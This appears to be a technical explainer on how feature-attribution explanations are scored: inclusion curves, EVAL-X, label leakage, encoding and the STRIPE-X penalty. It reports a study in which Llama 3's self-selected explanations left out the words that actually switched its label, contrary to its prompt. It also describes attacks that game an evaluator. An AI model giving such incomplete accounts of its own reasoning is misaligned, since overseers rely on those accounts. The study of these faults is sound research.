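In theory, the frequency of each mask doesn't matter as long as every subset has some chance of appearing, but with finite training it can matter a great deal. For the FastSHAP experiments, Jethani and colleagues divided each image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and trained the evaluator on masks drawn uniformly from all subsets, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each patch. The number of visible patches then averages 98, with a standard deviation of √(196 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.

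At the 10% point of the curve, the evaluator receives about 20 patches, which is 78 fewer than the training average, or about 11 standard deviations. Even the 25% point, with 49 patches, is 7 standard deviations below the average, and fewer than one training mask in a trillion would show so few. More than 99% of the masks show between 39% and 61% of the image. That range covers about a fifth of the inclusion curve's width, so most of the area comes from subset sizes that almost never occurred in the evaluator's training.

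The 2023 paper states only that every subset has a non-zero probability, which leaves room for many mask distributions. If the researchers used fair coins there too, the gap would be similar:

| Data | Features | Average visible | Standard deviation | Visible at n = 10 | Standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs | 125 | 62.5 | 5.6 | 13 | 8.9 |
| Discharge notes | 128 | 64 | 5.7 | 13 | 9.0 |
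| Retinal photographs | 289 | 144.5 | 8.5 | 29 | 13.6 |

On the 13-point grid, only the measurement at n = 50 would then fall within the range common in training, and it carries a quarter of the weight. The problem that led researchers to give up zero-filling would return, but in a milder form, because the evaluator would have been trained on inputs with missing features. It might extrapolate well from half-empty inputs to nearly empty ones. The AUROC results give some support for this, because the surrogates handled complete inputs well, and under fair coins those would be as rare as blank ones. But nearly empty inputs could still be harder, since adding features to a half-full input usually just confirms the prediction.

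Other mask distributions avoid the problem. To train the surrogate that FastSHAP uses to compute attributions, Jethani and colleagues drew masks from the Shapley kernel, which produces very small and very large subsets most often. With 196 patches, about 32% of these masks show 20 patches or fewer, and only about 8% fall in the range that fair coins usually produce. For an inclusion curve, the natural choice would be to draw the number of visible features first, with every number equally likely, and then choose that many features at random. The evaluator's training would then cover each subset size in proportion to its weight in the iAUC.

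Even that wouldn't make training masks look like real explanations. Twenty random patches are scattered over the whole image, while the top 20 patches in a ranking often form a cluster on one object. ROAR has an advantage because its models train on the same kinds of subsets they are tested on.

### Explaining the data or explaining the model

The evaluator's training target determines what the curve measures. Jethani and colleagues (2021) allow the target to be either the distribution of labels in the population or the output of a trained model.

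| | Explaining the data | Explaining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which features predict the real outcome? | Which features predict the model's output? |
| Evaluator learns from | True labels | The original model's probabilities |
| Curve scored against | True labels | The original model's predictions |
| Labelled data needed? | Yes | No, once the model exists |

FastSHAP's evaluation used the second approach, with an evaluator trained to reproduce the original model's probabilities from partial images. A perfectly trained evaluator returns the average of the original model's outputs over all inputs that share the visible features.

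The choice between the two targets can change which ranking scores best. Suppose a readmission model uses only the patient's symptoms, although age also predicts readmission. An evaluator trained on true labels gives a higher score to an attribution method that ranks age highly, even though the model doesn't use it. That score is useful to a researcher studying readmission, but misleading to an engineer who wants to know what the model does.

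It is unclear whether the 2023 iAUC evaluates explanations of the model or of the data. Jethani and colleagues define the surrogate's target as the true label distribution and score the curve against true labels, which amounts to explaining the data. In an appendix, however, they describe the surrogate as simulating the removal of features from the original model. If the surrogate did learn from the model's outputs, the score mixes the two goals. When the model is confidently wrong about a patient, an attribution method that correctly identifies the words behind the mistake would then get a lower iAUC, because including those words would lower the log-likelihood of the true label.

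Training on the model's outputs doesn't fully solve the engineer's problem either. Suppose a hospital record stores the same diagnosis in two fields, and the model reads only one of them. An evaluator that receives the other field can predict the model's output equally well, so the curve gives both fields the same credit. Jethani and colleagues regard this as a strength because a surrogate reflects how the model depends on the information in a feature, not on the feature's place in the model's calculations. But an engineer who plans to delete one of the fields needs to know which one the model reads, since deleting it would break the model, while deleting the other would change nothing. The engineer could find out by blanking each field in turn and running the original model, though the size of the change would again depend partly on how the model reacts to a blank.

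## Can an attribution method score well by leaking the label?

Most attribution methods explain one class at a time. When SHAP explains "readmitted", it gives "pain" a positive score and "denies" a negative one. When it explains "not readmitted", the signs swap, because with two classes anything that raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. Someone therefore has to choose the class, and with labelled test data it is natural to choose the correct one. The iAUC formula allows this, since the y in e(x, y) is the true label. Jethani and colleagues show that a method with access to the true label can score higher than the evidence in the input justifies. They distinguish three kinds of method:

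| Method | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent | The attribution vector e(x, c) changes with the class c, for at least some pair of classes | LIME, SHAP, SHAP-S, FastSHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad |
| Class-independent | The attribution vector e(x) depends only on the input | REAL-X, SHAP-KL, FastSHAP-KL |
| Predicted-label-dependent | A class-dependent method that always explains the class the model considers most likely | SHAP run on the predicted class |

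A method that explains the predicted label is formally class-independent, because the model computes that label from the input. Two patients with identical notes get identical explanations, even if only one of them later returns to hospital. A method that explains the true label can give those two patients different explanations.

### Hiding the evidence against the label

Label leakage occurs when a method given the true label chooses features that make that label look more likely than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a discharge summary that supports a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies" from "pt denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%. For a patient who was readmitted, the log-likelihood of the true label rises from −0.60 to −0.22.

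Hiding "denies" from every note would not pay, because it makes the prediction worse for patients who stay out of hospital. It pays only if the method knows who returned. The two-feature note from the Shapley example shows this. If 54% of patients with this note return, as the prediction from both features implies, the results are:

| Shown to the evaluator | Probability of the true label, if the patient returned | Probability of the true label, if not | Mean log-likelihood |
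|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.690 |
| "denies" for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| "chest pain" for everyone | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.746 |
| "chest pain" if the patient returned, "denies" if not | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.511 |

The last row shows what SHAP produces when it explains the true label. For "readmitted", "chest pain" has the higher Shapley value. For "not readmitted", the signs swap and "denies" comes first. One feature scores much better than both together, although the evaluator's predictions are correct for whatever features it receives.

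### A proof by example

Jethani and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that, for some class-dependent method and some data, the top n% of features can predict the true label better on average than the full input. Their proof is an example with two features. The first, x1, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the second, x2, is always 1/2. The label y is 1 with probability p = (x1 + x2)/2, and 0 otherwise. p is therefore uniformly distributed between 1/4 and 3/4.

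Since x2 never varies, x1 alone predicts the label as well as both features do, and x2 alone supports only a 50/50 prediction. A value of x1 above 1/2 favours y = 1, and a value below 1/2 favours y = 0. The method shows only x1 if x1 favours the true label, and only x2 if x1 favours the other label.

For the full input, the mean log-likelihood is:

```
2 ∫[1/4 to 3/4] ( p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ) dp
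  = 4 ∫[1/4 to 3/4] p ln p dp
  = 4 × (−0.2215 + 0.0589)
  = −0.650
```

The leading 2 is the density of p on an interval of width 1/2. The two terms in the bracket have the same integral because replacing p with 1 − p maps the interval onto itself. The numbers in the third line come from the antiderivative (p²/2) ln p − p²/4, which is −0.2215 at 3/4 and −0.0589 at 1/4.

With the explanation, nothing changes where x1 favours the label. Everywhere else, the evaluator gives the label a probability of 1/2 instead of something lower:

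```
4 ( ln(1/2) ∫[1/4 to 1/2] p dp  +  ∫[1/2 to 3/4] p ln p dp )
  = 4 × (−0.0650 − 0.0724)
  = −0.550
```

The inclusion curve starts at −0.693 with no features visible, rises to −0.550 with one and falls to −0.650 with both. The 0.10 gain with one feature over both comes entirely from the 37.5% of cases in which the method hides x1. Averaging over one and two features, as in the literal formula, gives an iAUC of −0.600. A ranking that always puts x1 first, the best possible without the label, gets −0.650.

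### Why the gain needs the true label

According to Lemma 2, no class-independent method can beat the full input on average, whatever the data. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A class-independent explanation gets all its information about the label through the input:

```
label  →  input  →  explanation
```

By the data processing inequality, an explanation computed only from the input has at most as much mutual information with the label as the input does. The explanation therefore leaves at least as much uncertainty about the label as the full input. The best attainable mean log-likelihood is the negative of this remaining uncertainty, so it can't be higher for the explanation than for the full input. The inequality doesn't apply to a method that also receives the true label, because information about the label then reaches the explanation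 directly.

Puli and colleagues derive exactly how far explanations that don't use the label fall short of the full input's score. The shortfall is the average KL divergence of the prediction based on the visible features from the prediction based on the full input. For "chest pain" shown to everyone, this is the divergence of a 70/30 forecast from a 54/46 one, or 0.056, which is the gap between −0.690 and −0.746 in the table. A KL divergence is never negative, so these explanations can't outscore the full input on average, whether for a single note or across all notes. A single patient's score can still rise. Someone who returned gets 0.70 instead of 0.54, but patients with the same note who did not return lose more than that on average.

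Explaining the predicted class protects against label leakage only if the model hasn't trained on the patients in question. A model that has memorized their outcomes would pass the true labels to the attribution method through its predictions.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses a stricter definition of label leakage, under which a method leaks if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of any label beyond what the values of those features already imply. By that definition, even a method that never receives the label can leak, because its selection may depend on features that it then hides. Lemma 2 doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that such a method can't beat the full input.

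### Overconfidence in the predicted class

Explaining the predicted class prevents leakage of the true label, but it can still make the predicted class look too likely. Lemma 3 shows this with three classes and two binary features, x1 and x2. x1 is 1 in 80% of cases, and x2 is 1 in 50% of cases. Class 1 is certain when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Otherwise, it has a probability of 0.5 and the other two classes have 0.25 each, so the predicted class is always class 1. The method shows x1 when x1 = 1 and x2 when x1 = 0.

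| x1, x2 | Share of cases | Class 1, full input | Shown | Class 1, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 0.5 | x1 = 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 1.0 | x1 = 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 0.5 | x2 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 0.5 | x2 = 0 | 0.9 |

In the last row, someone who sees only x2 = 0 has to average over the hidden feature, x1. In 80% of such cases x1 is 1 and class 1 is certain. In the other 20%, class 1 has a probability of 0.5, so its average probability is 0.9. The method has hidden the feature that lowers the probability to 0.5.

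The explanation makes class 1 look too likely in half of all cases and too unlikely in 40%. These errors lower the mean log-likelihood from −0.624 with the full input to −0.848 with one feature, as Lemma 2 requires. An inclusion curve therefore doesn't reward this overconfidence on average, but that doesn't help someone reading a single explanation. Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model predicts a 52% risk of death. If the highlights explain the predicted class, they may leave out findings that point towards survival, some of which could affect the patient's care.

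Removing truly irrelevant pixels shouldn't change the correct probability, but some researchers regard higher confidence as harmless or even as a good sign. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) reports that an image classifier was more confident about an explanation than about the original photograph, and attributes this to the removal of irrelevant background. But either the background counted against the predicted class, as x1 does in the last row of the table, or the network was reacting to the blank pixels.

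One older score even rewards this effect. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define "sufficiency" as the model's confidence in its predicted class given the explanation, minus its confidence given the full input. Higher is better, so the last row would score 0.4 for raising the model's confidence from 50% to 90%. A definition in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) avoids this by requiring the two confidences to be equal. The paper calls the extra pixels needed to reach equality "adjustment pixels". The requirement covers only one class, so the explanation could still shift probability between the others.

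### The true-label curves

Jethani and colleagues looked for leakage in practice by giving the true labels to seven class-dependent methods and drawing inclusion curves for the ECGs, retinal photographs and discharge notes. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, so the notes had six curves. They compared each curve with a horizontal line at the evaluator's mean log-likelihood for full inputs. On all three datasets, many of the curves rose above the line, meaning that a subset of the features predicted the true label better than the full input did.

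The curves of SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which favour features that preserve the full predicted distribution, stayed below the line except for the slight excesses already described on retinal photographs and discharge notes. In a further comparison on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the curve of SHAP-S, which was given the true label, rose above the line, but that of SHAP-KL did not. Both methods sampled 4,028 feature subsets per image, so computing effort can't explain the difference.

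### Leakage or evaluator error?

Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that evaluator error could also raise a curve above the line. They estimate the size of this error using the two KL methods, which never receive the label, so by Lemma 2 any excess in their curves must come from error. This excess was smaller than that of the class-dependent methods, so they conclude that leakage was the main cause of the class-dependent methods' excess.

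This conclusion doesn't follow. The proof of Lemma 2 covers arbitrary predictions, not just those of a perfect evaluator. However bad the evaluator is, its predictions from a label-blind explanation can't beat the true probabilities given the full input, apart from chance variation in the test set. So a label-blind curve can rise above the line only if the evaluator predicts poorly from full inputs, which makes the line too low. The amount by which SHAP-KL exceeds the line is therefore a lower bound on the line's error, and the actual error could be much larger.

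Suppose the line is at −0.60, the SHAP-KL curve peaks at −0.59 and a class-dependent curve peaks at −0.55. A perfect evaluator's line would be at −0.59 or higher. If that line is at −0.59, the class-dependent curve's peak is 0.04 above anything possible without the label. If it is at −0.54, the peak is below the limit, and leakage isn't needed to explain it.

The line may be too low. The retinal evaluator may have learned the original grade frequencies (73.5% normal, 2% most severe), which don't match the balanced test set. Suppose a photograph's features are 50 times as common in the most severe grade as in normal eyes. Considering only those two grades, an evaluator that had learned the original frequencies would give severe disease a probability of 0.58, while the correct figure for the balanced test set is 0.98. Puli and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the 2023 one, cite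 the retinal experiment as a case where evaluator error makes partial inputs score higher than full ones. They suggest that poor uncertainty estimates or reliance on misleading shortcuts may be the cause.

Overconfidence would have the same effect on the discharge notes. Suppose 75% of patients with a certain note return, but the evaluator predicts 95% from the full note. Its mean log-likelihood is −0.787. If it predicts 75% from a fragment, it scores −0.562, and the curve rises 0.225 above the line without any leakage. The researchers' check on full inputs used AUROC, which can't detect this error.

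A curve that stays below the line doesn't prove that the evaluator is accurate, either. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the label y is 1 when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads. Two other features are pure noise, but a faulty evaluator predicts y = 1 with certainty from one and y = 0 with certainty from the other. A method that never receives the label can compute it from the coin flips, then select the noise feature that makes the evaluator predict it. The explanation is worthless, but it gets a perfect score of 0 and its curve never exceeds the line.

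A better test for leakage would be to run the same method twice, once explaining the true class and once the predicted class. The two runs give identical explanations for every input the model classifies correctly, so any difference between the curves comes from the misclassified inputs. In the example for Lemma 1, the best model misclassifies 37.5% of cases, exactly those in which the method hides x1. If the method explains the predicted class, it always shows x1, and its score falls from −0.550 to −0.650. This comparison doesn't depend on where the line is. Jethani and colleagues plotted curves for true labels but tabulated areas only for predicted ones, so their tables don't give the difference.

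Correcting the evaluator's probabilities before drawing the line would also help. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that masking irrelevant parts of brain scans pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. The size of such errors depended strongly on the share of features removed, so they recommend fitting a separate linear adjustment of the model's outputs for each share. A surrogate evaluator should be less biased than their classifiers, which had not been trained on masked inputs. Their correction also aims to reproduce the model's own prediction on the full input, so any error in that prediction would remain in the line. For an inclusion curve, the correction would have to be fitted to true labels from patients outside the test set, at every n including 100. If class-dependent curves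 still rose well above the corrected line, that would be much stronger evidence of leakage.

Leakage can provably inflate the iAUC. It probably contributed to the true-label curves, but how much is unclear.

### Which class should a method explain?

The remedy is to withhold the true label from the attribution method, either by explaining the predicted class or by using a class-independent method such as SHAP-KL. Jethani and colleagues did this when they compared the areas under the curves for all ten methods.

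Explaining the predicted class does not remove the overconfidence described in Lemma 3. A reader could compare the explanations for all classes, but for a retinal photograph that means combining five heatmaps, one for each grade, into one judgement, which Jethani and colleagues call "perhaps unrealistic". A method such as SHAP-KL produces a single heatmap that takes all five grades into account.

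The researchers nevertheless defend class-dependent methods for questions about one fixed class. Suppose a model predicts which molecules stop a bacterium from growing. A chemist who wants to design such a molecule needs to know which chemical groups raise the predicted chance of success. The chemist can explain the class "stops growth" for every molecule, including those that fail. Because the explained class is the same whatever the label, the explanations can't leak the label.

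iAUC is a poor test of explanations of a single class, because it rewards features that predict whichever outcome occurred. In the two-feature note, "chest pain" correctly explains what raises the predicted risk of readmission, but showing it for every patient scores −0.746, which is worse than showing nothing. Jethani and colleagues leave open how best to evaluate such explanations.

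## Can the choice of features carry information that the features do not?

L2X, one of the four selection methods in the EVAL-X experiments, can classify handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image, even though that pixel may be a black background pixel that looks the same whatever the digit. As Jethani and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper, this is possible because L2X trains two networks together. The selector receives the whole image and picks a pixel, and the predictor receives only that pixel and predicts the digit. Since both networks are trained towards the same goal, they can learn a code, such as one corner pixel for a 3 and another for an 8. The selector then classifies the image, and the predictor gets the answer from the pixel's position.

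The paper proves that one feature per input is enough for such a code if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. A 784-pixel image with ten possible digit labels easily meets these conditions.

EVAL-X trains on random masks, so it never learns the code. When Jethani and colleagues gave it the pixels that each method had selected, its accuracy was much lower than that of the method's own predictor:

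| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy of 11.4% is barely better than guessing. The first three methods train their selector and predictor together, while REAL-X trains its predictor separately on random masks. On chest X-rays of normal and enlarged hearts, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% in the same comparison. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 of these X-rays, and they put REAL-X first almost every time and L2X last on average.

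Later work has found more codes of this kind. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a beer review for which a jointly trained selector picked just a full stop as the explanation for a positive rating. A full stop can signal a positive rating if the selector shows one only for positive reviews, even though it isn't evidence of good beer. They also trained a selector to keep 10% of each review without any incentive to keep useful words. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. The comparison probably overstates the problem. The first predictor generalized poorly to new reviews, so it may have memorized many of the fragments, and the second had never trained on fragments.

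Hiding a feature can also reveal information about its value. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) imagine an ice cream seller who makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If the selector blanks the temperature on every warm day, the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The explanation then leaves out the only feature that matters. To prevent this, they replace hidden values with random draws from the same feature's real values, which makes hidden features hard to recognize.

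### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a general definition that covers all these cases. An explanation consists of the values of the visible features and the selection, meaning the choice of which features to show. A method encodes if the selection carries information about the label beyond those values. Formally, this must hold for some explanations that the method produces with non-zero probability:

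```
p( y | x_v = a, E_v = 1 )  ≠  p( y | x_v = a )
```

Here v is a set of features and a is the list of their values. E_v is 1 if the method selects exactly the features in v, and 0 otherwise. In the L2X example, v is one corner pixel and a is "black". The pixel's value barely changes the probability of any of the ten digits, but L2X's selection of that pixel makes a 3 almost certain.

A method that always shows the same features or selects them at random can't encode, because its selection is unrelated to the label.

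Encoding, unlike label leakage, doesn't require access to the true label. L2X encodes its own classification of the image, so it can do this for unlabelled images. Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of leakage also covers methods that never receive the label, and is close to this definition of encoding.

Encoding is also harder to spot on an inclusion curve. A method that doesn't have the true label can't raise its curve above the full-input height on average, so the curve may look normal.

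### The hidden switch

A method can encode information in its choice of features even when every feature it shows is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the outcome, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. An explanation that shows the right image but not the troponin level leaves out the reason for choosing that image.

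In their experiments on artificial data with such a switch, REAL-X selected the switch for every input, while the three jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the method and dataset.

Puli and colleagues reduce the problem to three fair coins, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label y copies a, and if c is 0, it copies b. The copy is correct 90% of the time. A method could show only the coin that y copies, which is a if c is 1 and b if c is 0.

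Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give y = 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if y copies a) and 0.5 (if y copies b). But the method shows a only when y copies it, so y matches the visible coin 90% of the time. The difference arises because the method's choice of which coin to show depends on the hidden coin c.

EVAL-X estimates the probability from the visible values alone, so it predicts 0.7. Its mean log-likelihood for this method is 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3, or −0.441. A method that always shows c involves no encoding, but it scores ln 0.5, or −0.693, because c alone doesn't help predict y.

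### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues define two standards for an evaluation score:

- **Weak detection:** no encoding explanation gets the best possible score.
- **Strong detection:** every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model, meets neither standard. In the coin example, if ROAR removes the copied coin, the remaining two coins don't help to predict y, so the retrained model can do no better than chance. ROAR therefore gives its best possible score to an explanation that omits the switch.

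Retraining can also penalize a good attribution method. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good method highlights the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The retrained model can then infer the side from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy hardly falls and the method gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gaps in a way that makes them hard to locate, and skip the retraining.

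Other researchers still favour further training. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the top-ranked features instead of removing them, then retrains or fine-tunes the model on them. This is closer to an inclusion test, but a model trained on the pixels L2X selected could learn the code in L2X's selection. *F-Fidelity* (2024) avoids this by fine-tuning on random masks that don't depend on the explanations, much as EVAL-X does.

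EVAL-X achieves weak detection. Its best possible score is the one for the full input, and an explanation can reach it only if the visible values alone support the same predictions as the full input. The selection then adds no predictive information, so the explanation doesn't encode. In the coin example, showing c together with the copied coin reaches this maximum of −0.325. The selection still varies, but the visible value of c explains the variation.

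EVAL-X doesn't achieve strong detection, because it scores the copied coin (−0.441) higher than c (−0.693). If an explanation may contain only one coin, no explanation can reach the maximum score, and the one that scores best encodes.

### The effect on the area

An inclusion curve limits the number of features at every point to the left of n = 100, so iAUC can reward encoding. Puli and colleagues score single explanations and don't draw curves, but extending their example to whole rankings is simple. The areas below are a new calculation using the trapezoid rule:

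| Ranking | No coins | One | Two | Three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied coin, c, other coin | −0.693 | −0.441 | −0.325 | −0.325 | **−0.425** |
| c, copied coin, other coin | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 | **−0.509** |
| Always a, b, c | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.509 | −0.325 | **−0.543** |

Only the ranking in the top row encodes, and only when one coin is visible. It still has the largest area.

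Ordinary attribution methods can produce such a ranking without a jointly trained selector. If a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the exact Shapley values for the predicted class are 0.3 for a, 0.2 for c and −0.1 for b. The copied coin has the highest value for all eight combinations of coins. Exact SHAP would therefore encode at the first step, and its area would also be −0.425. Puli and colleagues construct another case where a model's attention weights, which some researchers use as explanations, encode in the same way.

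The size of the problem depends on how many features it takes to match the full input. If a dozen tokens contain all the evidence in a 128-token discharge note, the best explanations no longer need to encode once n reaches about 10, and the points before that have little weight on the 13-point grid. If the evidence is spread over the whole note, encoding could raise the score at almost every n.

Whether rewarding encoding is a flaw depends on the explanation's purpose. For someone who can look at only one coin, the copied coin is more useful than c. Rewarding encoding becomes harmful when people assume that hidden features don't matter. A researcher who reads thousands of explanations showing heart scans and chest X-rays, but never troponin, might conclude that troponin is irrelevant.

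### Cats, dogs and a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues also tested the scores on images with a coloured left half and two photographs on the right, one above the other. Each photograph shows a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the label describes the top photograph, and if it is red, the bottom one. They divided each image into four patches and compared five explanations, with higher scores better in every column:

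| Patches shown | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the likely label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the full prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant photograph only | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

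ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first, but it ranks those two encoding explanations above the bottom photograph.

The evaluator's errors also make encoding look better than it should. A perfect evaluator would give the top row a score of 0, because the colour and the relevant photograph fully determine the label, and would give the relevant photograph alone ln 0.75, or −0.29. With the real evaluator, the gap between these scores is 0.07 instead of 0.29.

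When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant photograph for every image, so it encoded too. In the 2021 experiments, where it could select several features, it had always selected the switch. Its separately trained predictor rules out a private code like L2X's, but REAL-X can still leave out a switch when it can select only a few features. Ellinson and colleagues nonetheless list it among the methods that avoid information leakage.

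STRIPE-X, the score in the last column, is Puli and colleagues' solution. It subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

```
STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I( selection ; label | visible values )
```

I is the mutual information between the selection and the label, given the visible values. It is zero if the method doesn't encode. To estimate it, the researchers train a network to predict from the visible values whether the method selected those features, once with the label as an extra input and once without. If the label improves the predictions, the selection carries information about the label that the visible values don't. The constant α, which they set to 20, scales the penalty.

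With perfect estimates, a non-encoding explanation has no penalty and scores at least as high as a blank input, which scores −0.69 when two labels are equally common. Any lower score is a sign of encoding. For the copied coin, the mutual information is 0.102, so with α = 20, STRIPE-X is −0.441 − 20 × 0.102, or −2.48. Any α above about 2.5 would put the score below −0.69.

Estimating the penalty is harder with images. For the relevant photograph alone, the exact mutual information is 0.216, but the published scores imply an estimate of only 0.023. An α of 2 would push the score below −0.69 if the exact value were used, but with the estimate α has to be more than 12. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α puts any given encoding explanation below any non-encoding one. But the less an explanation encodes, the larger α may have to be, so an α of 20 won't always be enough.

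A method that highlights the first word of every note doesn't encode, so under strong detection it must outrank every method that does encode, however useful that method's explanations are. STRIPE-X is therefore better for detecting encoding than for choosing the most informative explanation.

### Encoding by a language model

Puli and colleagues then used STRIPE-X to test explanations from Llama 3, a large language model. They generated 10,000 short reviews, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended with a switch, which was either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to label the opinion of the movie as positive or not and select the words that explained its label.

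For the example above, the model selected only "hollow". When the ending was an instruction to reverse the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the data, it left out the ending and selected the adjective that described the film.

The EVAL-X score for the five most common selections was −0.497, which is better than the score for a blank input and does not indicate a problem. The estimated mutual information was 0.114, so the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

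Puli and colleagues stress that the model encoded even though the prompt required it to include every word it had looked at. But the prompt also called for as few words as possible, and dropping the ending was the easiest way to save words. This prompt failed to prevent encoding, but one without the conflicting request might do better.

### Can a method game the evaluator?

Hsia and colleagues tried to get good EVAL-X scores for explanations that have nothing to do with a model's reasoning. They used a film review classifier that was 92.5% accurate. From each review, they picked the words that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data. They used no other information about the classifier.

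Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% below the classifier's. With one word, EVAL-X's accuracy was only 61.5%, so the explanation counted as caught. With ten words, it was 83.7%, just above the cutoff, although it varied by about five points between training runs. With 20 words it was 89.4%, and with 100 it was 92.4%, almost the same as the classifier's. They conclude that EVAL-X fails at the task it was designed for.

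Puli and colleagues reply that the best possible EVAL-X score rules out encoding, which is true when the score is log-likelihood but not when it is accuracy or AUROC, the measures Hsia and colleagues used. In the coin example, EVAL-X predicts the right label 90% of the time both from the copied coin alone and from all three coins. Accuracy is therefore the same for both, as is AUROC, but log-likelihood is −0.441 for the copied coin and −0.325 for all three. In their own simulations, Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC.

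This makes log-likelihood the better choice for iAUC, but the guarantee applies to explanations of unlimited size, and most of an inclusion curve measures smaller ones. The guarantee also assumes a perfect evaluator, and a second attack by Hsia and colleagues exploits the flaws of a real one. An attacker with access to the evaluator can search each review for a single word that makes the evaluator predict the label the attacker wants. EVAL-X's accuracy then equals the classifier's, whatever the word means.

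Keeping the evaluator secret helps only partly. Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it on the same data and chose words by majority vote among them. The resulting explanations passed the accuracy cutoff at lengths of 50 words or more, and the AUROC cutoff at every length tested.

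## Which ranking of features gives the largest area?

If a method doesn't receive the true label, its best ranking for iAUC is the one whose top features keep the prediction as close as possible to the full-input prediction, averaged over all n. Jethani and colleagues derive this in four steps:

1. Write the attribution vector as e(x), since it can't depend on the label. For each input, average the log-likelihood over the labels such an input can have, using their true distribution F(y | x).
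2. Subtract the log-likelihood of the label given all the features. This amount is the same for every ranking, so the best ranking stays the best.
3. The average difference between the two log-likelihoods is a KL divergence with its sign reversed.
4. The largest area therefore comes from the smallest divergence.

The best method, e*, is:

```
e* = argmin_e  E_x E_n [ KL( F(y | x) || F(y | top n% of x) ) ]
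```

The formula assumes a perfect evaluator. The ranking of one input's features doesn't affect any other input, so the best method can minimize the average divergence separately for each input.

In the two-feature note, where the full text supports a 54/46 forecast, the choice is between these two first features:

| Shown first | Forecast | Divergence from 54/46 |
|---|---|---|
| "denies" | 50/50 | 0.003 |
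| "chest pain" | 70/30 | 0.056 |

The ranking with the largest area starts with "denies", whereas SHAP, explaining the predicted class "readmitted", starts with "chest pain". Showing only "denies" gives the evaluator no information, since the forecast is 50/50 with or without it. The ranking that starts with "denies" still scores better because the full note supports a nearly average risk, so leaving the forecast unchanged lowers the score less than changing it a lot.

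In a more extreme case, one word in a 128-word note raises the risk from 50% to 90%, another lowers it from 50% to 10%, and together they cancel out. The other 126 words have no effect. The forecast is wrong only while exactly one of the two important words is visible. If they are next to each other in the ranking, that happens at only one subset size, so a ranking that puts them first has the same area for this patient as one that puts them last.

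### Distribution-aware methods

Jethani and colleagues call a method distribution-aware if it is class-independent, scores features by how far the label distribution moves when they are perturbed, and favors explanations that move it little. The definition allows any measure of distance between distributions and any kind of perturbation. REAL-X qualifies because it looks for a small set of features whose prediction has a low KL divergence from the full-input prediction.

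The ranking with the largest iAUC is distribution-aware, but not every distribution-aware method produces it, because the definition leaves open how a method should turn divergences into scores. The definition also allows encoding. In the three-coin example, showing the copied coin first and the switch second gives the smallest average divergence, and that ranking encodes at the first step.

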